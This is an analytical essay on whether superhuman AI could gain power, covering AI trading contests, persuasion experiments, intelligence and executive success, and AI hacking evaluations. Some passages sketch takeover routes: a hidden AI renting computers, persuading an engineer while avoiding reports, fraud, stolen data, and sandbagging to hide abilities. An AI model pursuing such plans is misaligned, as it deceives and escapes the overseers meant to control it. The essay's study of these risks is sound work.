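Economists disagree about how much size hurts ordinary mutual funds. *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?* compares funds with nearly the same past returns but different Morningstar ratings, which affect how much money a fund attracts. It finds little evidence that the extra money lowers returns. Farnsworth's *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)* (2025) argues that the model it revisits mishandles funds that are not at their best size. The evidence that large orders move prices is stronger than the evidence that this hurts large mutual funds.

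### Language models as traders

Since October 2025, several groups have let language models trade on their own at live prices. The start-up Nof1 runs the Alpha Arena contest. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* covers its first season, and Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* covers a round in which the models traded American technology shares. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave models real money to bet on events. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), models traded mainly currencies. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, recorded agents that users had set up to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, mostly with pretend money.

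| Test | Period | Traders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | 17 days from 18 October 2025 | 6 models, $10,000 each | Two made money; results ran from a 22.3% gain to a loss of over 62% |
| Alpha Arena, technology shares | Two weeks | 8 models in 4 contests, $10,000 each | 6 profits in 32 results; about a third of the money lost |
| Prediction Arena, on the exchange Kalshi | 12 January to 9 March 2026 | 6 models, $10,000 each | Losses of 16% to 30.8% |
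| HKU Business School | Six weeks from April 2026 | 10 models, $100,000 each | From a 9.9% gain to a 15.1% loss |
| Hyperliquid agents | 8 June to 15 August 2026 | 91 to 117 agents active at a time | In the last four days, 41% of trades made money, against 50% for human traders |

On a second betting exchange, Polymarket, the models in Prediction Arena lost an average of only 1.1%. Language models now forecast about as well as the best people, but a trader who is no more accurate than the market price loses money to fees.

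Most of these tests check only whether the models make money. This is a bad benchmark for shares, because a trader with no skill makes money in a rising market. Wang replayed three periods of the American stock market and compared the models with a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. Between January and November 2026, the fund gained 12.1%, while the six models' average returns ranged from a loss of 0.6% to a gain of 8.1%. None of the 91 runs earned significantly more than its exposure to the market and to common investing styles would explain. The models' trades did no better than randomly chosen shares from the same industry.

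A large gain over an index doesn't necessarily show that an AI can pick stocks. Klement (2026), in *AI cannot pick stocks*, describes a test on Chinese shares from the start of 2024 to April 2026. One model gained 85.3% while the index gained 36.9%, but another model lost 24.2%. Klement concludes that AI isn't ready to pick stocks.

Short trading runs are very weak evidence of a model's skill. In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model that differed only in a random setting ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, compared with a gap of 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026. After a year of trading, estimates of a model's skill were typically uncertain by 7.2 points. With that much uncertainty, it would take about 23 years to distinguish a real advantage of three points a year from luck.

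Contests with many entrants also produce winners by chance. If ten traders had no skill and luck typically moved their six-week results by eight points, the best would beat the worst by about 25 points on average, the same gap as in the HKU test. Business Standard cites a count of 11 trading contests. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two.

Many of the losses came from bad habits that developers could correct. The agents that Barton and colleagues studied typically used five times leverage whether markets were calm or volatile. When Wang's models replayed the crash of 2020, they held 69% of their money in shares at the peak and 14% at the bottom, then missed much of the recovery. A simple trend-following rule made more money than any of them in 2020 and 2026. These trials are therefore only weak evidence about how well a much better trader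 could do, though they are good evidence that the tested models were poor traders.

Some professionals already trust machines with large sums. NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025* (2026) reports that a Bridgewater Associates fund that relies mainly on machine learning has raised over $5 billion. The fund gained 11% in 2025, compared with 34% for the firm's main fund, though one year is too short to rank them.

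### Other ways to make money

Market efficiency limits only what an AI can earn by trading. It could also start companies, sell its labour or commit fraud.

If each of Karnofsky's 300 million AI copies earned $20,000 a year, together they would earn $6 trillion a year. So many new workers would lower wages, and the money would go to whoever controlled the copies, but these earnings don't depend on predicting anything better than other people do. A company can likewise profit by making something useful, even if every share price is correct. It needs customers, suppliers and time, so the limits on experiment and know-how apply instead.

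An AI could also make trading more profitable by breaking into companies' computers and reading their results before publication. In Wang's faulty test, trading ahead of the 178 late headlines earned 1.03% per trade, about the same as the edge in the $111 million example. Stolen information gives a trader an advantage that no amount of reasoning about public news could give. But investigators look for traders who repeatedly succeed just before announcements.

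An AI might not need a great fortune. In Bostrom's scenario, the machine needs enough money to rent computers and pay helpers while it stays hidden, and a few million dollars could cover much of that. Evidence that nobody can take a trillion dollars out of the stock market therefore doesn't rule out this kind of plan.

### Wealth that a state can take

Money gives its owner power over other people only while they honour the owner's claim to it. A trading fortune consists mostly of entries in the records of banks and brokers, which obey courts and governments. An AI would also have to trade through a person or a company, because brokers must check who their customers are.

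States have seized or frozen very large fortunes. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when the authorities arrested him in 2003, and most of his oil company's assets ended up with a state-controlled rival. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia went on fighting in Ukraine because it also had an army, factories and oil. An AI whose only resource was a brokerage account would have nothing comparable to use if that account were frozen.

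A state has to notice a threat before it can seize the money behind it, and large fortunes attract attention. News Anyway cites a report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked the Situational Awareness fund's banks for information after the fund's losses, as part of an investigation into the fund's trading. Smaller sums spread across countries and held in other people's names, with their consent, are harder to find.

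The owner can also spend the money before anyone takes it. Computers, weapons and political allies may remain useful after a court freezes the owner's account. Rich people and companies already buy political influence, which can make a government less willing to act against them. But hired helpers may leave when the payments stop, and a state that finds a data centre can cut off its electricity. The power an AI could buy therefore depends on how much of its money it spent on things that would keep working for it without further payment or official permission.

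## Does persuasion have a ceiling?

An AI with no army and little money would need people's help, and it might get that help just by talking to them. Bostrom counts social manipulation among the skills that would matter in a takeover. The strongest version of this view is that a superintelligence could talk almost anyone into almost anything. The opposing view is that people resist persuasion so well that even a perfect speaker would be only slightly more persuasive than the best human speakers.

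Yudkowsky tested the first claim informally, starting in 2002. He played an AI confined to a computer and exchanged typed messages with volunteers who were sure they would not let it out. He won three of five games. He never published the conversations, and only a bet was at stake, so the games are weak evidence about what a guard would do with a real AI.

### Why people are hard to persuade

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that persuasion has a low ceiling. If believing what they heard had usually harmed people, they would have evolved to stop listening. Since people rely on one another's words far more than chimpanzees rely on one another's signals, they must be good at filtering what they hear. They compare each claim with what they already believe, and if the two conflict, they accept the claim only if it comes with a good argument or from someone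 whose competence and motives they trust.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Mercier said that people who have guessed the length of the Nile move about a third of the way towards someone else's guess when they hear it. During the Korean War, captors starved, beat and exhausted prisoners and made them study communist texts, but Mercier recalled only two converts. The usual count is 21 Americans who refused to go home, which is still very few out of the more than 4,000 who survived captivity.

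Election campaigns provide better evidence because researchers can contact some voters at random and compare them with the rest. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on whether contact and advertising change whom Americans vote for, and found an average effect of zero. They then ran nine experiments of their own, which gave them about ten times as much statistical evidence on personal contact, and the average was again zero.

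An average effect of zero can include some successes. According to Mother Jones, contact a few months before an election changed people's choices, but the effect wore off by Election Day. Kalla and Broockman also describe how the campaign group Working America used early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls and intuition. The gain came from choosing voters who were easier to persuade, so a machine that could run many such experiments cheaply would benefit even if it spoke no better than a person.

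AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (Heninger, 2023) gives a different reason to expect a ceiling. Some activity in the brain is chaotic, so even an excellent simulation of a person's brain would stop matching the real one within about a second. This is a good argument that a superintelligence couldn't find a phrase that controls a particular person by testing thousands of sentences on such a simulation. It is a much weaker argument against persuasion through ordinary conversation, in which a speaker hears each reply and can adjust.

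People may also be less careful about choices that hardly matter to them. Mercier accepts that an appealing advertisement can affect which of two nearly identical toothpastes someone buys. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* objects that this leaves room for manipulation. An office worker may care as little about approving a routine request as a shopper does about which toothpaste to buy, even if the approval gives a machine something it badly needs.

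### What makes a machine persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 messages on American political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns. The leading models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, and a model that already does both every time can't become more persuasive by improving at them.

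Persuasion has more room to improve in conversation. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported an experiment in which 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with the model GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This fits Mercier's claim that people respond to good arguments. But in 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories, so an argument doesn't have to be true to persuade people.

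*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study so far. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model and then rated their agreement again. Conversations with two of the models changed opinions 41% and 52% more than 200-word messages from the same models. The table shows what else made a difference.

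| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in training | 1.6 | Higher, if later training was the same |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, of similar size | 3.5 | Down 12.5 points |
| Choosing the best of 12 or more replies, open-source models | 2.3 | Down 2.2 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | Down from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o |
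| Training on earlier successful conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) | Up 4.9 points |
| Tailoring arguments to the listener | 0.4 | Not reported |

Making models larger would not, by itself, soon make them irresistible. If each tenfold increase in computation adds 1.6 points, raising the effect from 12 points to 50 would take about 24 tenfold increases. But developers made GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive just by changing its later training, about the same gain as from using 160 times more computation. Diminishing returns to size therefore do not limit persuasion itself.

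Tailoring added so little that Heninger's point about simulating individual brains hardly affects these results. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims models made using that combination would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

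The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that tries to give as many supporting facts as possible starts to run out of true ones.

### Machines against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. Each listener typed messages to a person or a model without being told which. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid to do research and could win up to £1,000.

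| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, the debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average.

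In this experiment, the AI's advantage came from writing more in the same time, with no sign that its arguments were better. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

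The listener's reading speed limits how much an AI can gain by making more claims. The AI averaged 6.5 replies of 294 words per conversation, or about 1,900 words, which take eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Cutting the claims to a third made the AI about four points less persuasive. Tripling them might add another four points, but the listener would have to read for 24 minutes. Beyond some point, a machine would need better arguments rather than more of them, and nobody has measured how much those could add.

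Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether listeners felt their partner had lied (0.05). This counts against Mercier's view that people are good at filtering what they hear. Mercier (2017) had considered whether minds that evolved in a different setting might be gullible when facing new challenges such as clever marketing. A stranger who makes 37 factual claims in 15 minutes is another new challenge. Even so, most listeners moved only part of the way toward the persuader's position.

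In the last experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some first talked to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and others talked to Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Canvassers also do much of their work face to face, so they may have been less persuasive when typing.

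Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation experiment doesn't quite test this, because many people are happy to give a few pence to a children's charity. But it makes the prediction less plausible, since the AI clearly beat trained people at getting others to give up money.

When Hackenburg and colleagues asked the same people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

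### Millions of listeners or a few

These experiments measured the effect of one short conversation on people who had agreed to take part. The AI's lead held across several studies, models and kinds of opponent, but none of the studies took place in a real campaign, where people can ignore the message. Mercier thinks attention is the main limit on AI persuasion. He says that if an AI wrote a more persuasive book than any human could, hardly anyone would read it, and those who did would probably already have strong views.

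Suppose a candidate is losing by 100,000 votes in an election with ten million voters. Switching 50,000 voters would produce a tie, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If one conversation in 20 switched a vote, the candidate's AI would need a million conversations. It could easily hold them all at once, but if only 2% of voters agreed to talk, it would have 200,000 conversations and switch 10,000 votes, reducing the gap to 80,000. A more persuasive AI could close the gap by switching one listener in four, but an ordinary one could also close it by getting five times as many people to talk.

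Rivals would try to persuade the same voters, so each side's strength would matter only relative to the other's, as in Hirshleifer's contest formula. If an AI and an elite debater argued opposite sides to the same people and their effects offset each other point for point, the net shift toward the AI's side would be only about five points. That could decide a close vote but not overturn a large majority. We don't know whether the effects would offset this way, because each listener in the experiments heard only one side per conversation. If both sides used the same company's AI, that company could favour one of them by choosing what its models will argue for.

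Distrust might protect people from AI persuasion, but there is little evidence so far that it does. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. Mercier expects that people who could no longer tell real evidence from fake would mostly stop changing their minds. That would hinder an AI that needed people to believe something new, but help one that only needed them to ignore a warning about the AI itself.

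An AI could be much more persuasive over a long relationship than in a single conversation. For example, a conversation might shift someone's opinion by 12 points, with 40% of that shift remaining a month later. If the effects of monthly conversations added up, the total shift would eventually reach 20 points after each conversation and fall to 8 before the next. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that close to 40% remained after one month, but nobody has tested whether the effects add up. Later conversations might repeat old arguments and have less effect.

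An AI might also persuade people more effectively once they have had time to learn to trust it. Mercier says that people judge a source partly by its record, so a friend who has fixed your computer becomes the person you ask next time. An AI that has given someone good advice for a year has earned trust in the same way. If it then gave false advice on one important matter, its record would make the listener more likely to believe that advice. Mercier's evidence for a low ceiling on persuasion comes largely from advertisers, politicians and captors, whom people have good reason to distrust, so it is less reassuring about a trusted assistant.

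An AI might also need to persuade only a few people, such as the engineers who control its computers. Suppose there are 20 of them and each has a 5% chance of agreeing to help. If the AI can ask them all, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one helper. But if each engineer who refuses has a 20% chance of reporting the request, the AI's chance of finding a helper before anyone reports a request is only about 21%. This kind of plan depends on the most persuadable person in the group and on what the others do, so average shifts in opinion are a poor guide to whether it would work. Companies can make such a plan much harder to carry out by requiring several people to agree to any important change.

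### Bribes, threats and fraud

An AI can get people to do things without persuading them that those things are right. A bribe or a threat changes what a person gains or loses by refusing. Fraud deceives people about the situation, such as who is asking, without changing their values. A ceiling on persuasion would limit none of these directly, so evidence that people rarely change their political opinions doesn't show that they would refuse to help a hostile AI.

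Bribes and threats require resources, and their effects usually end when the payment or the danger does. Mercier says the Korean War converts he recalls only wanted the beatings to stop and returned to the United States as soon as they could. Someone who sincerely believes in a cause doesn't need to be paid or guarded, so real persuasion would be very useful to a machine with few resources. However, the experiments suggest that the machine would have to keep renewing that belief.

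Fraud requires fewer resources than bribery. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with computer-generated fakes of his colleagues. The employee already believed that he should follow instructions from senior staff, so the criminals only had to imitate them. A phone call to a known number would probably have exposed the fraud. But calling back gives no protection when the instruction really comes from an AI that the company has put in charge of payments.

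## Has superior intelligence turned into power so far?

People already differ in intelligence, and some machines have outperformed everyone at particular tasks for decades. If intelligence reliably brings power, this should show in who runs large organisations, what the owners of superhuman programs have gained, and how the world has changed since general AI models became very capable.

### Clever people in high office

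For decades the Swedish armed forces tested nearly every man in the country at 18. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2017) matched the results of 1.3 million men with their later careers. About 26,000 of them had become chief executives. The table compares the median chief executive of a large company (one with more than about $1.3 billion in assets) with all 1.3 million men.

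| Trait | Share of men whom the median large-company chief executive exceeds |
|---|---|
| Height | 74% |
| Cognitive ability | 83% |
| Non-cognitive ability | 92% |
| All three combined | 95% |
| Income | 99.9% |

Barak and Edelman cite Swedish army scores to support their view that intelligence adds little to long-term strategy. A cognitive score above 83% of men corresponds to an IQ of about 114, which is good but not rare. "Non-cognitive ability" is a psychologist's rating of qualities such as persistence, initiative and emotional stability. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median chief executive, and nearly all of those who went into management never ran a large company. The three traits explain only about a tenth of the extra pay that these chief executives receive.

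In the same data, about 17% of large-company chief executives came from the top 4% of men in cognitive ability, so a man in that group was about five times as likely to run a large company as a man outside it. Most chief executives still came from the other 96% because that group is so much larger. The very able can therefore have a large advantage even when the average score among people in power is modest.

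*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) found that among 59,000 Swedish men, average cognitive ability rises with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levels off at one standard deviation above the mean (an IQ of about 115). The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. Differences in prestige between doctors, judges, members of parliament and other high-status professions were also unrelated to ability (Linköping University, 2023).

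Neighbouring Finland and Norway don't have this plateau. A study by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö of more than 350,000 men in each country, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), found that average ability rises most steeply among the highest earners. An earlier draft using the Finnish data, Terviö's *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), found that 29% of men in the top 1% of earners had scored in the highest of the test's nine bands.

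Terviö calls the difference from Sweden a mystery. One possible reason is that high earners can take some of their income as returns on capital instead of wages. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, found that cognitive ability predicts Swedes' capital income much better than their earnings from work, so a study of wages could miss much of what clever people gain. But Finland's tax system also encourages people to take income this way, so this can't be the whole explanation. A plateau found in only one of three Nordic countries is weak evidence of a general limit on what people gain from intelligence.

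### Differences within the top 1%

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed American children with very high test scores since the 1970s. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* reports on 1,586 of them, all in the top 1%, who took the mathematics part of a university entrance test by age 13. Over the next 25 years, those with higher early scores were more likely to obtain a patent or publish scientific research, even among people with the same level of degree. When researchers divided a group from the top 1% into quarters by ability, 13.2% of the top quarter had patents, compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter.

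*Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* concludes from such results that ability does not stop mattering above some level. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, reviewed the wider research on creativity and also found little consistent evidence of a threshold. But the effect need not be strong. In one analysis they cite, the correlation between test scores and creative achievement in science was only 0.19.

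The mathematically precocious children in these studies went on to achieve a great deal, though few became powerful. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2015) reports that, four decades later, the members of two groups together held 681 patents, and 4.1% had permanent posts at major research universities. Only 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. That share is probably still far higher than in the general population, but the figures don't separate the effect of ability from those of education and ambition. Makel (2016) describes 259 people who had scored even higher as children, at about the level of one child in 10,000. By the age of 40, 37% had doctorates and 9% had patents.

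An inventor's ability can lead directly to a patent, but a would-be chief executive has to persuade a board to appoint them. The board may care more about persistence or experience than intelligence, partly because a chief executive can hire people who are better at mathematics. In companies, clever people often work for less clever ones. A superintelligent machine could be in the same position, at least at first, though its employers might come to depend on advice they couldn't check.

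### Gaps larger than any between people

Simple arithmetic shows why we can learn little from these studies about much greater differences in cognitive ability. The Swedish figures imply that about 150 of the 1.3 million men, or roughly 1 in 9,000, ran a large company. Suppose every man has a score for career success that depends partly on cognitive ability and partly on everything else, and the highest-scoring 1 in 9,000 get the top posts. If both parts follow a bell curve, a correlation of about 0.24 between ability and success would put the median chief executive above 83% of men in ability.

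The table shows the chance of getting a top post in this model. In the middle column, each further gain in ability adds as much to success as the one before. In the last column, gains beyond three standard deviations add nothing.

| Standard deviations above average ability | Chance if gains keep helping | Chance if gains stop helping at three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 5,300 |
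| 3 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 900 |
| 10 | 9% | 1 in 900 |
| 20 | 87% | 1 in 900 |

We can't tell from the Swedish data which column is right. Only about one man in 740 scores more than three standard deviations above average, and the army's highest band groups everyone in the top 4% together. The American study covers higher scores and finds no levelling off in patents, but even a one-in-10,000 score is less than four standard deviations above average.

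A weak link between intelligence and success among people could therefore become very strong, or disappear, for a mind far outside the human range. The table also depends on extending a scale based on ranking people to a machine unlike any person. Nobody knows what ten standard deviations would mean for such a machine, so the percentages illustrate the uncertainty and are not forecasts.

### Programs that excel at one thing

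Machines already far surpass humans in some narrow fields, but none has brought its owners dominance. The chess engine Stockfish is free, and its developers have gained little beyond respect. AlphaGo made DeepMind famous. AlphaFold earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and trading programs have made the owners of the Medallion fund very rich.

This record isn't good evidence of weak returns to intelligence, because people who expect superior intelligence to be decisive would have predicted the same record. They wouldn't expect a chess program to take over anything, since it has no goals outside the game and can only choose moves. It can't notice that it needs more computers, earn the money for them or persuade anyone to provide them. Similarly, pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for half a century, and nobody treats their lack of power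 as evidence that arithmetic is useless.

Owners also lose much of their advantage when rivals can get the same tool. If every chess player trains with Stockfish, they all improve and nobody gains on the others. DeepMind has published AlphaFold's predictions for anyone to use.

Medallion is the most informative of these cases, because Renaissance kept its methods secret and money can buy almost any other resource. Its long success is evidence that superior prediction can bring large gains, but the fund could not keep such returns on much larger sums. A general program facing this limit could try to make money elsewhere, which a narrow one cannot do.

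The narrow programs show that a machine can be far ahead in one skill without being any good at others. This weakens any direct inference from a superhuman score on one kind of test to a superhuman ability to gain power.

### Proofs, programs and the economy

General AI models can do many more kinds of work, so their record is more relevant. Genewein and colleagues list some of what these models did in 2026. The models produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer could check. They found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that could give users privileges they shouldn't have, and drafted repairs. They also translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in less than two weeks, which would take someone converting 200 lines a day 2,500 working days.

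The economy changed much less. Noah Smith, on Noahpinion, described productivity growth in 2026 as fairly robust but nothing amazing. There were slightly more long-distance lorry drivers than a decade earlier, although many people had expected AI to replace them before mathematicians.

One reason is that the amount of work a machine saves is a poor measure of the result's value. A program rewritten in a new language may be faster or easier to maintain, but its users can do much the same things with it as before. The apparent refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis likewise made no practical difference to planning.

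Even valuable gains in one kind of work can be hard to see in national statistics. Suppose programming makes up 3% of an economy's costs, and AI halves the cost of producing the same programs. Total costs then fall by 1.5%. Over three years, that adds about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which ordinary year-to-year variation could hide. Even if programming became free, the direct saving would be only 3%, not counting any gains from the extra programs people produced.

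The most impressive AI results are expensive to repeat. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a given AI task falls by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years. Some economic effects may therefore come long after the capability first appears. By then, many suppliers could offer the same work at a similar price, and a buyer would gain no lead over rivals who also used it. Genewein and colleagues make an exception for contests such as cyber-defence, where people may still need the best models.

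Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, has a different explanation. He thinks AI is close to godlike where known facts lead smoothly to an answer and someone can check it, as in coding, mathematics and most administrative work. But he thinks most of what matters comes from complex systems, where a smarter reasoner still needs new facts. If he is right, AI's economic effects there will stay modest even after the models become cheap. If the main reason is instead delays and frictions, capability should quickly produce results wherever an agent can act without waiting for people or materials.

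### An attack in 32 steps

Newer AI models get further than older ones in simulated attacks on computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, from exploring it to gaining full control. A human expert would need well over ten hours. In 2026 the institute compared models that could each read and write the same amount of text. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Allowing ten times as much text raised the number of steps by at most 59%, so about 18 months of improvements in the models helped far more than the extra text did.

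In April the institute reported that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, was the first to finish the whole attack. With a larger allowance of text, it succeeded in three of ten attempts. Because there were so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

A model that is only slightly better than its predecessor can go from almost always failing at a long attack to usually completing it. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96% chance of success at each step to finish 30% of its attempts. With a 90% chance it would finish only 3%, and with 99% it would finish 72%.

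The simulated network was an easy target in some ways, because no defenders tried to stop the attack and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Developers may also have trained the newer models specifically on hacking, in which case the improvement doesn't reflect general intelligence alone. But in 2026, AI laboratories' agents also entered real computer systems without authorisation.

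These results fit the view that capability quickly becomes effective where there is little friction. They don't refute Barak and Edelman, who expected AI to surpass people at hacking because an attacker soon finds out whether each step has worked. Access to a network also falls far short of lasting control over what depends on it. Once the owners notice, they can disconnect machines, change passwords and restore their data from backups. An attacker would have to turn its access into money, influence or computers of its own before the owners shut it out.

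### Tests that would separate the positions

Researchers could learn more from experiments designed to make the positions disagree. The table gives four possible tests and what each position predicts.

| Test | Better thinking is decisive | Returns fall off near the human level | Capability lies mainly in societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world results of successive models with equal resources | Keep rising far beyond the best human teams | Level off near the best human teams | Depend more on access to records, staff and suppliers than on the model |
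| Largest handicap a model can overcome | Grows with each model | Stops growing in open-ended contests, but not in games like chess | Stays small against opponents backed by a whole society |
| Forecasts of world events from the same information | Models pull far ahead of the best people | Models and the best people stay close | Pooling varied forecasters helps more than a better model |
| Experiments needed for each discovery | Keep falling | Soon stop falling | Fall mainly when laboratories share what they learn |

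For the test with equal resources, researchers could give successive models the same money and tools to run small businesses. Each model would need to run many businesses at once, because luck has a large effect on profits. If profits typically vary by 50% between businesses run by the same model, researchers would need about 100 businesses per model for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement. Giving half of the businesses access to an established firm's records and staff would show how much their success depends on what other people have already learned. To test the argument from numbers, researchers could also compare one copy of a model with a thousand copies.

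Profits that level off would be evidence of a ceiling only if the models were still getting smarter, because otherwise the developers might have run out of ways to improve them. The clearest sign would be several generations of models that keep improving at mathematics and code but earn no more from the same budget.

Researchers could estimate the quantities in Hirshleifer's formula by running contests with handicaps. Suppose a model attacks simulated networks whose defenders have more computers and staff than it does, and it wins half the time when they have eight times its resources. If strength is effectiveness times resources, the model is eight times as effective as the defenders, whatever the value of m. When they have four times its resources, it is therefore twice as strong as they are. If it then wins 80% of the time, its odds of winning are four to one, so m = 2. Repeating the test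 with each new model would show whether the handicap that models can overcome keeps growing. The odds games measure this handicap for chess, but nobody has measured it for a contest between organisations.

On ForecastBench, where entrants can see market prices and search for news, the best AI system and the superforecasters are roughly tied. A fair test would give people and machines the same documents and hide the market prices. If the machines did much better, that would mean people had been overlooking a lot in the evidence they already had.

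Researchers could count the experiments needed for a discovery by giving successive models the same robotic laboratory, the same starting records and the same goal, such as finding a cheaper way to make a certain protein. They would count experiments instead of days because a faster robot would shorten the time without any better thinking. The count would also give an estimate of β, the measure of skill at choosing tests that Luuk's model has to assume. The count can't fall below the number of results needed to distinguish between the possible answers, so how quickly it approached that minimum would show how much room for better thinking was left.

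These tests could all mislead if a model performed badly on purpose. A model hiding its abilities, as in Bostrom's takeover scenario, would produce the same flat results that believers in a ceiling expect.
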